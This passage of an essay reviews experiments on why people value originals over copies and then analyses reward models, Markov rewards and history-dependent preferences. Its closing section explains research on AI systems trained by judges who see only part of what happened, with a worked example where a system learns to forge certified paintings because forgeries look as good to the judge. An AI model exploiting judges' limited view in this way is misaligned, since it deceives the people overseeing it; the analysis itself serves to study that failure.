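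This result favours contagion over achievement only as an account of identity. Someone can deny that the duplicate is *Dawn* and still value it just as much. In the covered-bridge experiment, participants judged value directly, and the creative act made a clear difference.

Celebrity possessions separate contact from achievement more cleanly, because the celebrity usually didn't make them. Newman, Gil Diesendruck and Bloom found in 2011 that people who are more sensitive to contagion want the belongings of admired celebrities more and find those of disliked celebrities more repellent. Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, cite Newman and Bloom's later study of celebrity auctions as evidence that people pay more for things that were physically closer to their source. They also cite evidence that buyers prefer low serial numbers, which mark pieces as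 closer to the moment of creation.

Contact with a person can also lower an object's value. In her doctoral thesis, *Two Sides of the Same Mind*, Hawley-Dolan (2013) showed 40 adults and 43 children 12 artworks and 12 useful objects, and said that a nice or a mean person had made or owned each one. Both age groups liked things less if the person was mean. She expected a mean maker to reduce liking for an artwork more than a mean owner would, but whether the person had made or owned it made no difference. This is hard to explain on the achievement account, since an owner contributes nothing to a painting. In a second study, participants also rated how good each picture was, and the artist's character had a larger effect on liking than on judgments of quality.

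### The United States and India

Most of these participants were American or British. *Individualism and the Extended-Self* (Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues, 2014) compared 241 adults in the United States and India, recruited online. Each person imagined a machine that makes exact copies, then valued one original and its duplicate. The object was a painting by a famous artist, a sweater that had belonged to President Kennedy, a dinosaur bone or a moon rock. The score averaged three answers on a scale from 0 to 100: the object's price as a percentage of the original's stated market value, how much the person would like to own it, and whether it belonged in a museum.

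| Object | US original | US duplicate | US gap | Indian original | Indian duplicate | Indian gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 75.8 | 38.5 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 57.0 | 12.9 |
| Kennedy's sweater | 78.5 | 28.6 | 49.9 | 59.9 | 49.1 | 10.8 |
| Dinosaur bone | 83.6 | 43.9 | 39.6 | 73.0 | 45.0 | 28.0 |
| Moon rock | 79.8 | 49.0 | 30.8 | 76.0 | 44.0 | 32.0 |

Americans preferred the original in every case. Indian respondents did too, though their preference was not statistically significant for the sweater. The two countries differed clearly on the painting and the sweater, which get their value from a particular person, but not on the bone and the moon rock, which come from a distant time or place. For the painting, most of the difference came from the duplicate, which Indian respondents valued 18 points higher than Americans did. They valued the original only about 6 points lower.

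Each cell of the table is based on only about 30 people, so the study could easily have missed a real difference for the dinosaur bone, where the gaps were 39.6 and 28.0. The researchers ran the experiment again with 609 people. They set every original's value at $10,000, asked only about money, and replaced Kennedy with the respondent's favourite living celebrity, in case Indians cared less about an American president. This time Indian respondents valued the original sweater above its copy. Americans still showed larger gaps than Indians for the painting and the sweater, and again there was no detectable difference between the two groups for the bone or the moon rock.

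Gjersoe and colleagues attribute the difference to American individualism, which they say makes people value objects linked to unique persons. Earlier studies suggest that the alternative they consider, that Indians are less sensitive to contagion, is wrong. For example, Indian adults worried about receiving even a skin graft or a pacemaker from a bad person, while Americans worried mainly about internal organs such as the heart. The case against this alternative seems good, but the case for individualism is weaker. The researchers inferred individualism from nationality, although two countries can differ in many other ways, and they report no measure of how individualistic each respondent was.

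The preference for originals appears in both countries, but its size depends on who is judging and on the kind of history the object has. A preference model trained on the pooled answers would learn a gap of about 25 points for the painting, which is too small for the Americans and twice the Indian figure.

### Which explanation fits?

The experiments offer evidence on four explanations of the preference: expected resale price, uniqueness, achievement and contagion.

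Resale price does not seem to fully explain the preference for originals. Many of the studies asked what an object was worth, and people may have guessed what others would pay. But the preference extends to objects with no resale value, such as a child's old blanket, and to questions that have little to do with money. In *What's wrong with an art fake?*, Wolz and Carbon showed people the same replicas of paintings by famous artists, labelled either as originals or as copies. People rated the picture's quality, and even the artist's talent, lower when the picture was labelled a copy.

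Not every experiment of this kind has found an effect on enjoyment. In a 2001 study that Wolz and Carbon discuss, Helmut Leder presented van Gogh paintings as fakes. People found the supposed fakes less familiar but no less pleasant. Wolz and Carbon rightly criticise the study's sample of 12 participants, which makes the null result weak evidence either way.

Uniqueness also does not fully explain the preference for originals. The silver goblet and the Queen's goblet each had one copy, but children preferred the original only in the Queen's case. Liao, Meskin and Fletcher (2020), in *The Vanity of Small Differences*, tested uniqueness and contagion by surveying 286 visitors to an exhibition of six tapestries by the artist Grayson Perry, then asking 199 Americans the same questions online. Perry had designed the tapestries on a computer and had a Belgian firm weave eight copies of each.

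In both settings, people who felt more strongly that the tapestries contained Perry's essence also rated their artistic quality higher, by about 0.23 points for each point on the seven-point contagion scale. People who thought the tapestries were more unique rated them higher online, by about 0.41 points for each point of uniqueness, but not in the museum. Newman and Bloom's finding that contact matters more when a work is unique did not replicate in either setting.

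These are only correlations. The researchers tried to run an experiment by telling half the participants about the computerised looms and the eight copies before they rated the tapestries, but the information barely changed what people believed about contact or uniqueness. Visitors who loved the tapestries may just have been more willing to agree that they contained "the true essence of Grayson Perry". The study shows that the link with contagion holds outside the laboratory, but it doesn't show that belief in contagion raises artistic value.

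That leaves achievement and contagion, and each explains cases that the other can't. Achievement accounts for the covered bridges, and contagion accounts for the Queen's goblet and a celebrity's sweater. Neither does much to explain the value of a moon rock, which nobody made and whose value doesn't come from a famous owner. People most likely care about several kinds of history, and which kind matters depends on the object.

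Some psychologists try to explain all of these findings with psychological essentialism, the tendency to treat things as having a hidden nature that makes them what they are. Hood and Bloom compare the children's reasoning to adult ideas about essences, and van Gerven, Land-Zandstra and Damsma (2019), in *From Hitler's Sweater to Dinosaur Fossils*, propose an essentialist account of authenticity in general. Gelman and Echelbarger more carefully distinguish essence from history. As they use the term, an essence is inborn and belongs to a whole category, such as wolves, while a history is acquired by one particular object. Their example is the plain white bag that Neil Armstrong took to the moon, which looks almost like rubbish but is thrilling because of where it has been.

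This distinction seems right, and it limits what the experiments can prove. One person may believe that some of Armstrong remains in the bag, while another may only care that the bag went to the moon, and most of these studies would record the same answer from both. Belief in contagion is a more plausible explanation when people recoil from a disliked person's belongings. Even then, the preference need not be irrational, as Korsmeyer argues in defending the value people place on touch.

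### The same work with a different label

Researchers can use generative AI to run a new version of the forgery experiment. Viewers often cannot tell whether a person or a program made a picture, so researchers can show everyone the same picture and change only whether it is labeled as human-made or AI-made. In *Defending humankind* (2023), Kobe Millet and colleagues reported four such experiments with 1,708 people. Participants liked an artwork less when it was labeled as AI-made, because they found it less creative and so felt less awe. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a similar result from 565 people, who rated identical paintings lower on liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when the paintings were labeled as AI-made.

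The average effect is fairly small. *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (de Rooij, 2025), a meta-analysis combining the results of many studies, found that knowing AI was involved had a small negative effect on sensory responses to art and on emotion and liking, and a moderate one on judgments about knowledge and meaning. This fits Kulka's division between aesthetic and artistic value. Results varied a lot between studies, depending on age, style and setting, and de Rooij doubts that the bias is a fixed feature of how people see art. He told PsyPost, in *Bias against AI art is so deep*, that the bias looked particularly strong in online studies and that he plans to test it in galleries.

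Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Where does the bias begin?*, ran three of the more careful label experiments. They generated 200 paintings with the image model Gemini 3 Pro Image and showed more than 240 people pairs of one AI painting and one human painting, asking them to pick out the AI one. They kept 94 AI paintings that people could not identify better than chance, so every painting in the main experiments was AI-made, regardless of its label.

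In the first experiment, 65 people saw paintings in pairs, one labelled human-made and the other AI-generated, and rated each from 1 to 7. The same paintings averaged 5.29 with the human label and 4.87 with the AI label, a difference of about 0.42 standard deviations. Showing the two labels side by side probably enlarged the effect, as the researchers acknowledge.

The second experiment tested whether the bias comes from a quick impression or from reflection. Some of the 126 students saw each painting for half a second while holding a four-digit number in memory, and rated it on intuition. The others looked for at least five seconds and had to think about the painting before rating it. The AI label lowered ratings by 0.11 points in the hurried group and 0.45 points in the reflective group.

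Wang and colleagues conclude that the bias arises mainly when people try to find meaning in a picture. That is plausible, but they told the reflective group to "actively consider the intended creative meaning", and an AI label gives people reason to think that this meaning is missing. The result therefore applies to viewers who look for an intention, and viewers who reflect on colour or composition might show less bias.

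In the third experiment, 127 people saw paintings either with a label alone or with a label and about 30 words of neutral description, such as a suggestion that a snowy scene might evoke stillness or longing. The descriptions reduced the penalty for the AI label from 0.40 to 0.12. The researchers argue that they did so by making AI-labelled pictures more interesting rather than more pleasant, but the evidence is thin, because the estimated effects through interest and through pleasure did not reliably differ. The reduction itself is clear, and it means that the weight people give to origin depends on what else they read about the object. A dataset of bare labels could therefore exaggerate that weight.

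### Stories, effort and intention

*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no statistically significant differences in how readers rated short stories credited to a human, credited to an AI, or shown without an author. The model Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two stories of about 200 words, and each of 254 readers saw one of them with a line naming a human author, a line naming Claude, or no author line. The average of four seven-point ratings (creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend) was 4.72 for stories credited to a human, 4.52 for those credited to Claude and 4.37 for those with no author named.

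This result doesn't show that readers are indifferent. With about 80 people per label, the 95% confidence interval for the human–AI difference runs from roughly −0.25 to +0.65, which includes the 0.42-point difference that Wang and colleagues found for paintings. The average also combines different responses, since readers with a low opinion of AI were more willing to recommend the story if they thought a human had written it, while those with a high opinion were not. Each reader also saw only one label, so nothing prompted a comparison. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* describes a related pattern in research on trust, where people penalised AI-written text only when they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI work.

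The label did change what readers believed about the story's history. They estimated that the human author had spent 148 minutes on it and Claude 6 minutes. Readers who guessed a longer time also enjoyed the story more, including those who thought Claude had written it. They may have treated effort as a sign of quality, but if effort strongly increased enjoyment, a label that cut the estimate by a factor of more than 20 should have reduced enjoyment too. Perhaps readers who enjoyed a story inferred that it had taken longer to write. Todasco and Cesare's exploratory analysis doesn't resolve this, because its results differ between the two stories.

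Effort may also be the wrong thing to measure. In *Beyond ethics and aesthetics*, Dolese (2026) argues that people value art by reconstructing a human performance that connects an intention, a process and a result, and that AI breaks this connection even when the result is beautiful. The paper is theoretical and presents no new data, but its argument fits Wang and colleagues' finding about meaning.

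In three experiments with 651 people, Carson and colleagues found that creators also saw their own AI-assisted work as less authentic than work they had made alone. The difference was statistically linked to a sense that the work contained less of their love, even after controlling for effort, uniqueness, quality and expense. Because the participants were judging their own work, the result doesn't show that audiences care about love in the same way.

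*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes two general weaknesses of label experiments. These experiments usually ask for ratings after people have looked at the work, which makes it hard to tell whether a label changes what people see or what they are willing to say. They also tend to use works that all come from the same source, which isolates the effect of the label but can't show whether the true source matters. Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin have found that language models also prefer works labeled as human-made.

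### When nobody says who made it

Most pictures online carry no reliable label, so viewers have to guess whether a human made them. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed a public test in which 11,123 blog readers judged whether humans had made each of 50 pictures, 26 of which were made by AI. The median reader got 60% right, only a little better than chance. Readers also named their favourite picture, and 9,152 of them had judged whether a human made it.

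People called their own favourite picture human-made 76.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% when other people judged the same pictures. After adjusting for differences between people and between pictures, people were an estimated 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite. This association was positive for all 50 pictures and about as strong for AI-made pictures as for human-made ones. Among people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite, compared with 60% of its strongest supporters. But in every opinion group, between a third and two fifths of people chose an AI-made favourite that they believed was human-made.

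People may enjoy a picture more because they think a human made it, or they may think a human made it because they enjoy it. In this test, they named a favourite after judging whether a human had made each picture, so some may have chosen from those they had already called human. To check, Chen and colleagues reanalysed a poetry experiment in which 230 people rated each poem before guessing its author. Each extra point on a seven-point scale was associated with a rise of 11.5 percentage points in the chance of calling the poem human, although readers on average preferred the AI poems.

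The order of the questions makes it less likely that people chose favourites to match earlier answers, but a reader may guess whether a human or an AI wrote a text long before being asked. Chen and colleagues accept that their data can't fully separate the explanations. The difference matters for a preference model. If belief about the maker increases enjoyment, people's choices between unlabelled works already contain a preference about origin, and that preference favours AI-made works that people mistake for human ones. If enjoyment produces the belief, the same choices may reflect only what people saw or read.

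## Can a reward model rank two objects that look the same?

A reward model cannot rank two objects if it receives the same input for both, no matter how strongly people prefer one of them or how many of their choices the model trains on. Adding one piece of input that differs between the objects is enough to remove this limit.

### Equal inputs get equal scores

A reward model scores some description f(x) of a painting, such as the pixels of a photograph, and never the painting itself. Suppose the descriptions of the master's painting A and its perfect duplicate B are identical, so f(A) = f(B). Then:

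1. The model computes r(x) from f(x) alone, so r(A) = r(B).

2. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores, which is 0.

3. The predicted chance that a judge picks A is therefore 1 / (1 + exp(0)) = 0.5.

Suppose that informed judges pick A 90% of the time. The model's penalty is −ln 0.5, or 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), whichever painting a judge picks. A model that predicted 90% would have an average penalty of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or 0.325 nats, which is the lowest possible average for these choices. Neither more data nor a larger model can close this gap, because step 1 holds for every function of f(x). The penalty is also 0.693 for every setting of the model's parameters, so training on even a million such comparisons would not change them.

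Comparisons with other objects do change the score that A and B share, but the result is wrong for both. Suppose people choose A over a third painting, C, 90% of the time, but choose B over C only 50% of the time. If the data contain equal numbers of each comparison, the model effectively learns that people choose "this picture" over C 70% of the time. The gap between the shared score and C's score is then ln(7/3), or about 0.85, which is too low for A, the original, whose correct gap is 2.20, and too high for B, the copy, whose correct gap is 0.

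A model that compares two items directly, without scoring each one, would do no better. If it receives two identical inputs in random order, nothing in the inputs identifies which one is A, so 50% is again its best prediction.

In practice, two photographs are never identical pixel for pixel, so a large model could memorise which one won. That would lower the penalty on the training data but would not help with a new original and its duplicate. The pixel differences would help there only if photographs of originals differed systematically from photographs of copies, for instance because museums have better lighting, in which case the model would have learned to reward good lighting.

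However, f(A) = f(B) can hold even when B is an imperfect copy of A. If a photograph of a metre-wide canvas is 512 pixels across, each pixel covers about two millimetres, which is wider than most cracks in old varnish. A one-line description such as "oil painting of a woman reading a letter" leaves out far more. A model with a coarse enough input may therefore be unable to distinguish the original from an ordinary copy that an expert would spot at once.

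### Adding the origin

Now give the model one more bit, o(x), which is 1 if the master painted the object and 0 if not. The simplest model that uses it is

r(x) = g(f(x)) + w × o(x)

where g scores the appearance and w is a weight that training can adjust. A and B have the same appearance, so g cancels, and the difference between their scores is w. The best-fitting weight is ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2. The model then predicts that judges pick A exactly 90% of the time, and the average penalty falls to 0.325 nats.

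A single fixed weight on origin is enough for this pair but not for objects in general. In Newman and Bloom's experiments, a maker's hands-on work added far more value to a sculpture than to furniture, so the weight has to vary with the kind of object. A neural network that receives both the appearance and the origin can learn this. One bit for origin may also be too little, since it doesn't distinguish a famous fake such as *Emmaus* from a forgery that fooled nobody. The model's input has to include every difference in history that changes an object's value, but it can leave out the rest.

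Models of the art market show how much such records can matter. In *Deep Learning for Art Market Valuation*, Mei, Moses and colleagues (2025) trained models on repeated sales at major auction houses, using both images and tables of facts about each work. The artist's identity and the work's previous sales contributed most of the predictive power. Images made a distinct contribution mainly for works coming to market for the first time, which have no earlier price. These models predict prices, which matter to speculators as well as art lovers, and an earlier price is informative partly because it already reflects what buyers thought of the picture. Still, a model restricted to images would lack the most useful inputs.

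### Scorers that receive only pixels

Many image scorers have this restriction. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) audits four current ones: LAION-Aesthetics, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward. The audit changes a single attribute of a picture, such as skin tone, and measures how far the score moves. Some of the scorers also take a text prompt, so the audit uses the neutral prompt "a photo" for them to ensure that only the image affects the score. In the same test, A and its perfect duplicate would have to get the same score.

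Used in this way, an image scorer builds in aesthetic empiricism, the view, defended by Beardsley, that a picture's aesthetic value depends only on how it looks. A scorer that receives only pixels must give two pictures with identical pixels the same score, whatever its developers think about forgery. If the scorer also accepts a prompt, a developer could include the picture's provenance there. But a prompt normally describes the picture a user asked for, so if it says "painted by Vermeer", the scorer might only measure how much the picture looks like a Vermeer.

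An empiricist could reply that these scorers are meant to measure aesthetic value, and that a picture's origin belongs to artistic value, as in Kulka's division. That defence would be fair if developers used the scores only to measure beauty. But *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers widely use the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor as a general measure of quality. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on images selected with the predictor. Researchers also use it to grade the output of image generators, and many treat a score of 6.5 as the threshold for a high-quality image.

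Taylor and colleagues ran about 330,000 artworks through the predictor. Only one of 762 images of works by Picasso scored at least 6.5, and none of the 479 by Dalí or the 107 by Warhol did, compared with 208 of the 214 by Édouard Cortès, a painter of Paris street scenes. The audit can't separate the possible causes. The missing history may partly explain the low scores, since much of Picasso's importance lies in having done something first. But the predictor also learned from a narrow group of people, mainly English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts, and it generally gives higher scores to realistic pictures.

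Different raters would not remove the limit. If the raters had loved Picasso for his originality, the predictor could have learned only to reward pictures that look like Picassos, including new pastiches. It might also learn to recognise *Guernica* and score it highly because it is famous. The pixels would then be evidence about the work's history, but the predictor would give the same score to the canvas in Madrid and a good poster of it.

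In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) built a similar reward model for robotics. It takes two camera images and a written goal, such as opening a drawer, and returns one number. They designed it to depend only on the current state and "not on history". It ranks pairs of states correctly more than 80% of the time over most of the range of reward differences, but its accuracy falls when the difference is very large. Krack and colleagues attribute this to states that look alike but have very different rewards. For example, the model can't determine the exact frame in which an object slips from the gripper. A better camera angle might help there, because the slip is part of the current state, but it wouldn't help with the two paintings, which differ in their history.

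### Rewards over time

A reinforcement learning agent receives a reward at each step, so a series of rewards might capture history that a single score misses. Most researchers in the field accept what Richard Sutton called the reward hypothesis, that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. They also usually assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

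*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks can't be expressed by any Markov reward. This is true for each of the three ways of stating a task that the paper considers: as a set of acceptable policies (rules for choosing actions), as a ranking of policies, and as a ranking of the sequences of states and actions that an agent might go through. One such task is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, where the agent may choose any direction but observes only its position. Whether a step north is right depends on whether the earlier steps were north, and the agent's position doesn't record that.

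Another example has two states, each with the actions left and right, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. It can choose left in the first state and right in the second, or the reverse. If a Markov reward makes both policies optimal, then left and right are both optimal in each state. But then choosing left in both states is also optimal, which the task forbids.

Abel and colleagues found an efficient algorithm for deciding whether a Markov reward can express a given task. They left history-based rewards to later work, partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with length that such rewards may be impractical to learn.

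Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what preferences must be like for the hypothesis to hold with a Markov reward. They start from preferences over whole histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. They first assume four standard axioms of decision theory:

- Completeness: the preferences compare every pair of options.

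- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.

- Independence: mixing X and Y with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.

- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences meet these conditions exactly when there is a utility function u for which the preferred gamble is always the one with the higher expected utility.

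A preference for originals can satisfy all four axioms, so nothing in this part of the theory makes it irrational. A single number is also enough to express it. If H is the history so far and t is the next step, the reward for t can simply be the utility that t adds:

r(t; H) = u(H followed by t) − u(H)

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But Bowling and colleagues point out that each reward depends on the entire history, so an agent generally can't compute it from its latest observation. An agent with limited memory may not be able to compute it at all.

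A Markov reward therefore needs a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Take two possible futures, X and Y, and put the same first step t before each of them. The axiom requires the difference in value between them to shrink or stay the same, by a factor γ(t) that depends only on t and lies between 0 and 1:

u(t, X) − u(t, Y) = γ(t) × (u(X) − u(Y))

The original version avoids utilities and states the same condition as indifference between two gambles. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when utility follows this rule:

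u(t, H) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(H)

Here H is whatever follows t, r(t) is the Markov reward for t, and γ(t) is a discount on everything that comes later. The future counts in full when γ(t) is 1 and not at all when it is 0.

### The axiom applied to a painting

Suppose an agent may watch the master paint a canvas (P) and may later display that canvas (D). The agent's observation of the display shows the canvas but not who painted it. Its owner wants the following values:

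| History | Value |
|---|---|
| D: displaying the canvas, maker unknown | 4 |
| P: the master paints, but nobody displays the canvas | 0 |
| P, then D: displaying it after the master painted it | 10 |

An empty history has value 0, so the rule applied to P alone gives r(P) = 0. Applied to P followed by D, it gives 10 = 0 + γ(P) × 4, so γ(P) = 2.5. The axiom requires γ to be at most 1, so no Markov reward can express these values. Adding a reward of 6 when the master paints would bring the total for the last history to 10, but it would also give 6 to a painting that stays in a crate forever.

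Removing the upper limit on γ would allow the three values in the table, but it would not be enough if the agent had another canvas to display. Bowling and colleagues show that without the limit, the fifth axiom amounts to a weaker condition, that adding the same first step to two futures never changes which one is better. The discount still applies to everything after P, not just to the master's canvas. Suppose the agent also has a different-looking canvas by someone else, and displaying that one is worth 6 whether or not the agent has watched the master paint. Without P, the agent should display the other canvas, because 6 is more than 4, but after P it should display the master's, because 10 is more than 6. Matching these values would require γ(P) to be 2.5 for the master's canvas and 1 for the other, so no single value works.

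Recording the maker in the observation removes the problem, because "displaying a canvas by the master" and "displaying a canvas of unknown maker" become different steps, with rewards of 10 and 4. With r(P) = 0 and γ(P) = 1, the rule gives 0 + 10 = 10 for the master's canvas, and the other canvas keeps its value of 6. Bowling and colleagues suggest this kind of repair in general. They read Abel's two-state example as a violation of the fifth axiom, and cite later work by Abel's group that fixes the violation by constructing a richer state.

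Both the designer who sets the rewards and the agent need this record. Bowling and colleagues allow for a designer who observes more than the agent does. A designer who knows the maker could assign a reward of 10 to one canvas and 4 to an identical one. But the agent couldn't tell which canvas to hang, and the difference in reward would seem random to it.

### Reward models with memory

If an agent did watch the master paint, it could remember that itself. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) built reward models that store information about the past in a hidden state, a short list of numbers updated at every step. The models compute each reward from this hidden state and the latest state and action. They learn both how to update the hidden state and how to compute rewards from it, using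 only the total score for each run.

In the Key task used by Early and colleagues, an agent moves around a flat area and earns a reward in a treasure zone only if it has already visited another zone to collect a key. The model receives only the agent's position, so the same spot in the treasure zone may or may not earn a reward, depending on whether the agent has collected the key. A reward model without memory had an average squared error of 7.76 in predicting the total reward, while the three models with memory had errors between 0.36 and 0.49. When they plotted the hidden states of their best design, the runs with and without the key formed separate groups.

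Early and colleagues also trained agents on the true rewards but without the hidden information, and these agents did badly. This supports the point about the designer who knows the maker: a correct reward is of little use to an agent that can't observe what the reward depends on. A program rather than people produced all the scores in these experiments, so the experiments show that such models can recover a dependence on the past, but not that people's judgments depend on the past.

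*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) used human choices, though the judges were the researchers themselves, who watched pairs of short clips of simulated robots and picked the better one. The model computes each reward from everything in the clip up to that moment and learns how much weight each moment deserves. On four maze tasks, agents trained on its rewards scored 49.4 on average, compared with 20.2 for a memoryless reward model and 58.8 for agents trained on the true reward. Its rewards also trained a one-legged robot to do double backflips, a task where the reward has to depend on how many times the robot has already turned. The memoryless model failed at this task.

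Memory alone probably doesn't explain the maze results. Kim and colleagues also tested an older model that had memory but weighted every moment equally, and it scored only 24.3. Their model did well even when a program with a memoryless reward made the choices, which suggests part of its advantage comes from giving agents more helpful rewards. The backflip is better evidence for memory, because the task can't be described without memory.

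People's moral judgments can depend on sequences too. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, asked 21 participants whether an agent was behaving respectfully in a small grid of orchards, each with its own owner. The participants' explanations mentioned 12 features of its behaviour. Some are visible in a single step, such as whether the agent is in its own orchard, but others depend on earlier steps. Some participants cared whether the agent picked up rubbish before taking apples, and some thought entering a neighbour's orchard was respectful if the neighbour had done it first. For them, the same act is respectful or disrespectful depending on what happened earlier, just as the same canvas is worth 10 or 4.

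Blair and colleagues gave a language model a text version of each whole run, along with what the participant had said about respect, and asked it to predict the participant's judgment. Its balanced accuracy, which counts both kinds of judgment equally, was 68%. A simpler version scored 59%. Both versions read whole runs, but the simpler one lacked the part of the conversation that prompted participants to reflect on their definitions, so the nine-point gain shows the value of that reflection, not of seeing the whole run. The evidence that history matters comes from the participants' explanations.

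### How much of the past to keep

A model that stores everything would soon have too much to learn from, so researchers look for compact summaries of the past. One is the reward machine, which *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes as a finite-state automaton, meaning a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them. Adding the machine's current state to the agent's observation makes the reward Markov again. A reward machine for the master's canvas would need only two states. It would start in "maker unknown", where the reward for displaying the canvas is 4, and move to "by the master" when the agent watches him paint it, after which the reward is 10.

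With many canvases, the agent needs a separate record for each one and has to keep track of which canvas is which. If someone swaps A for B while the agent is recharging, its memory of the master at work will still be accurate, but it will attach that memory to the wrong painting.

Researchers have also tried to learn reward machines from data. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends them to noisy rewards and gives an algorithm for learning them. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) tries to infer a machine from an agent's behaviour alone, without observing any rewards. Several machines can explain the same behaviour, so it looks for one with the fewest states. This is sensible, but the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour may leave out a part of the past that she cares about and that has not yet affected her choices.

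Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, asks how little of the past a decision-maker must remember to evaluate plans step by step. The theory merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, the decision-maker is indifferent between them under every shared plan for the future, and they remain equivalent after any shared next step. Haskell proves that, under certain conditions, this gives the smallest memory that works. For the canvas, that memory would include who painted it but not the weather that day, unless the owner cared about the weather. The method requires preferences that are already known, so it can be used to store a history-dependent value but not to discover one.

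### Why memory is not enough

All of these methods still use single-number rewards. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, defines a reward that depends on every observation and action so far, and the agent still maximises an expected sum of numbers. Bowling and colleagues note that lists of rewards can express some goals that a single Markov reward cannot. But a list with one number for beauty and another for historical importance would not help rank the two paintings, because if A and B produce the same input, they also produce the same list.

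The proof about identical inputs also applies to memory. If a robot first sees A in a gallery, it records the same sequence of images and actions that it would have recorded if B had hung there instead. Any reward computed from that sequence, however long, must be the same in both cases.

So the model needs a record of the object's past. Outside a simulation, that record will nearly always come from someone else, who may be mistaken or lying. Training also has to include choices by people who knew the objects' pasts, since judges who can't tell the two objects apart will choose between them at random.

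## Can preference data reveal how much people care about a past they cannot see?

Judges almost never see an object's past, so they choose based on what they believe about it from evidence such as a certificate. Their choices can still reveal how much the past matters to them, but only if the evidence varies enough to change their beliefs and the preference model has a roughly accurate estimate of those beliefs. Otherwise, training may produce a model that assigns value to the certificate instead of the history behind it.

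### Choices that depend on beliefs

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model feedback from judges who see only part of what happened. Two objects with identical inputs defeat a model that lacks information. Here the AI system has the information and the judge lacks it, for instance because the system itself commissioned the painting. The model works as follows:

1. Let s be everything that happened. Its true value to the judge is G(s), which reinforcement learning researchers call the return.

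2. The judge sees only an observation o, which may be the same for several different values of s.

3. From o, the judge forms a belief B, which gives a probability B(s | o) to each thing that might have happened. The expected value of o is then the sum of B(s | o) × G(s) over every possible s, written (B·G)(o).

4. The judge chooses between two observations by the Bradley–Terry rule, using these expected values.

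Standard training leaves out the judge's belief about what happened and treats each choice as a judgement of what really happened. If the same events always produce the same observation, then with unlimited data, training learns (B·G)(o) for each s, up to a constant. This value is how good s looks to the judge, so a system trained on it will do whatever looks best to the judge on average. Lang and colleagues show that methods without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimisation, have the same problem.

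For example, suppose an original is worth 10 to a judge and a copy 2, and a certificate makes her 95% sure that a canvas is authentic. A certified canvas is then worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 = 9.6 to her. A model trained in the standard way gives this score to every certified canvas, including the forged ones.

### When forgery scores higher

Suppose an AI system supplies certified paintings. A genuine work costs 3 and a forged one 0.5, and the developers subtract the cost from the learned score. The judge doesn't see the cost, since a suspiciously low one would reveal the forgery. The forgery scores 9.6 − 0.5 = 9.1 and the genuine work 9.6 − 3 = 6.6, so the system learns to forge. The true values, after subtracting the same costs, are 1.5 for the forgery and 7 for the genuine work.

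Making the judge more suspicious of certificates would not fix this, because both scores would fall by the same amount and the forgery would still be 2.5 ahead. Suspicion helps only if the system can offer evidence that a forger can't. Suppose the system can film the master at work for an extra cost of 2, and the film leaves the judge certain.

| Option | True value | Score if judges are 95% sure of certificates | Score if judges are 30% sure |
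|---|---|---|---|
| Forged, with certificate | 1.5 | 9.1 | 3.9 |
| Genuine, with certificate | 7 | 6.6 | 1.4 |
| Genuine, with certificate and film | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With trusting judges, the system forges. With suspicious ones, it films every painting, which produces originals but wastes 2 on each. Lang and colleagues define a term for each of these failures by comparing the policy that training favours with a reference policy, here the truly best one:

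- Deceptive inflation: the judge overestimates the favoured policy by more on average than she overestimates the reference policy, and the favoured policy looks better to her.

- Overjustification: the judge underestimates the favoured policy by less on average than she underestimates the reference policy, but its true value is lower.

Forging is deceptive inflation, because the judge overestimates a forgery by 7.6 and doesn't overestimate a genuine work. Filming is overjustification, because it removes an underestimate of 5.6 but lowers the true value from 7 to 5. Forging technically counts as overjustification too, since it removes the underestimate of 0.4 that the trusting judge makes about genuine works. Neither definition requires the system to intend anything.

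Lang and colleagues prove that whenever the favoured policy is not truly best and the truly best policy is not favoured, at least one of these failures occurs. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. The favoured policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best one, so this difference is larger for the favoured policy. It must therefore have a higher average overestimate, a lower average underestimate, or both.

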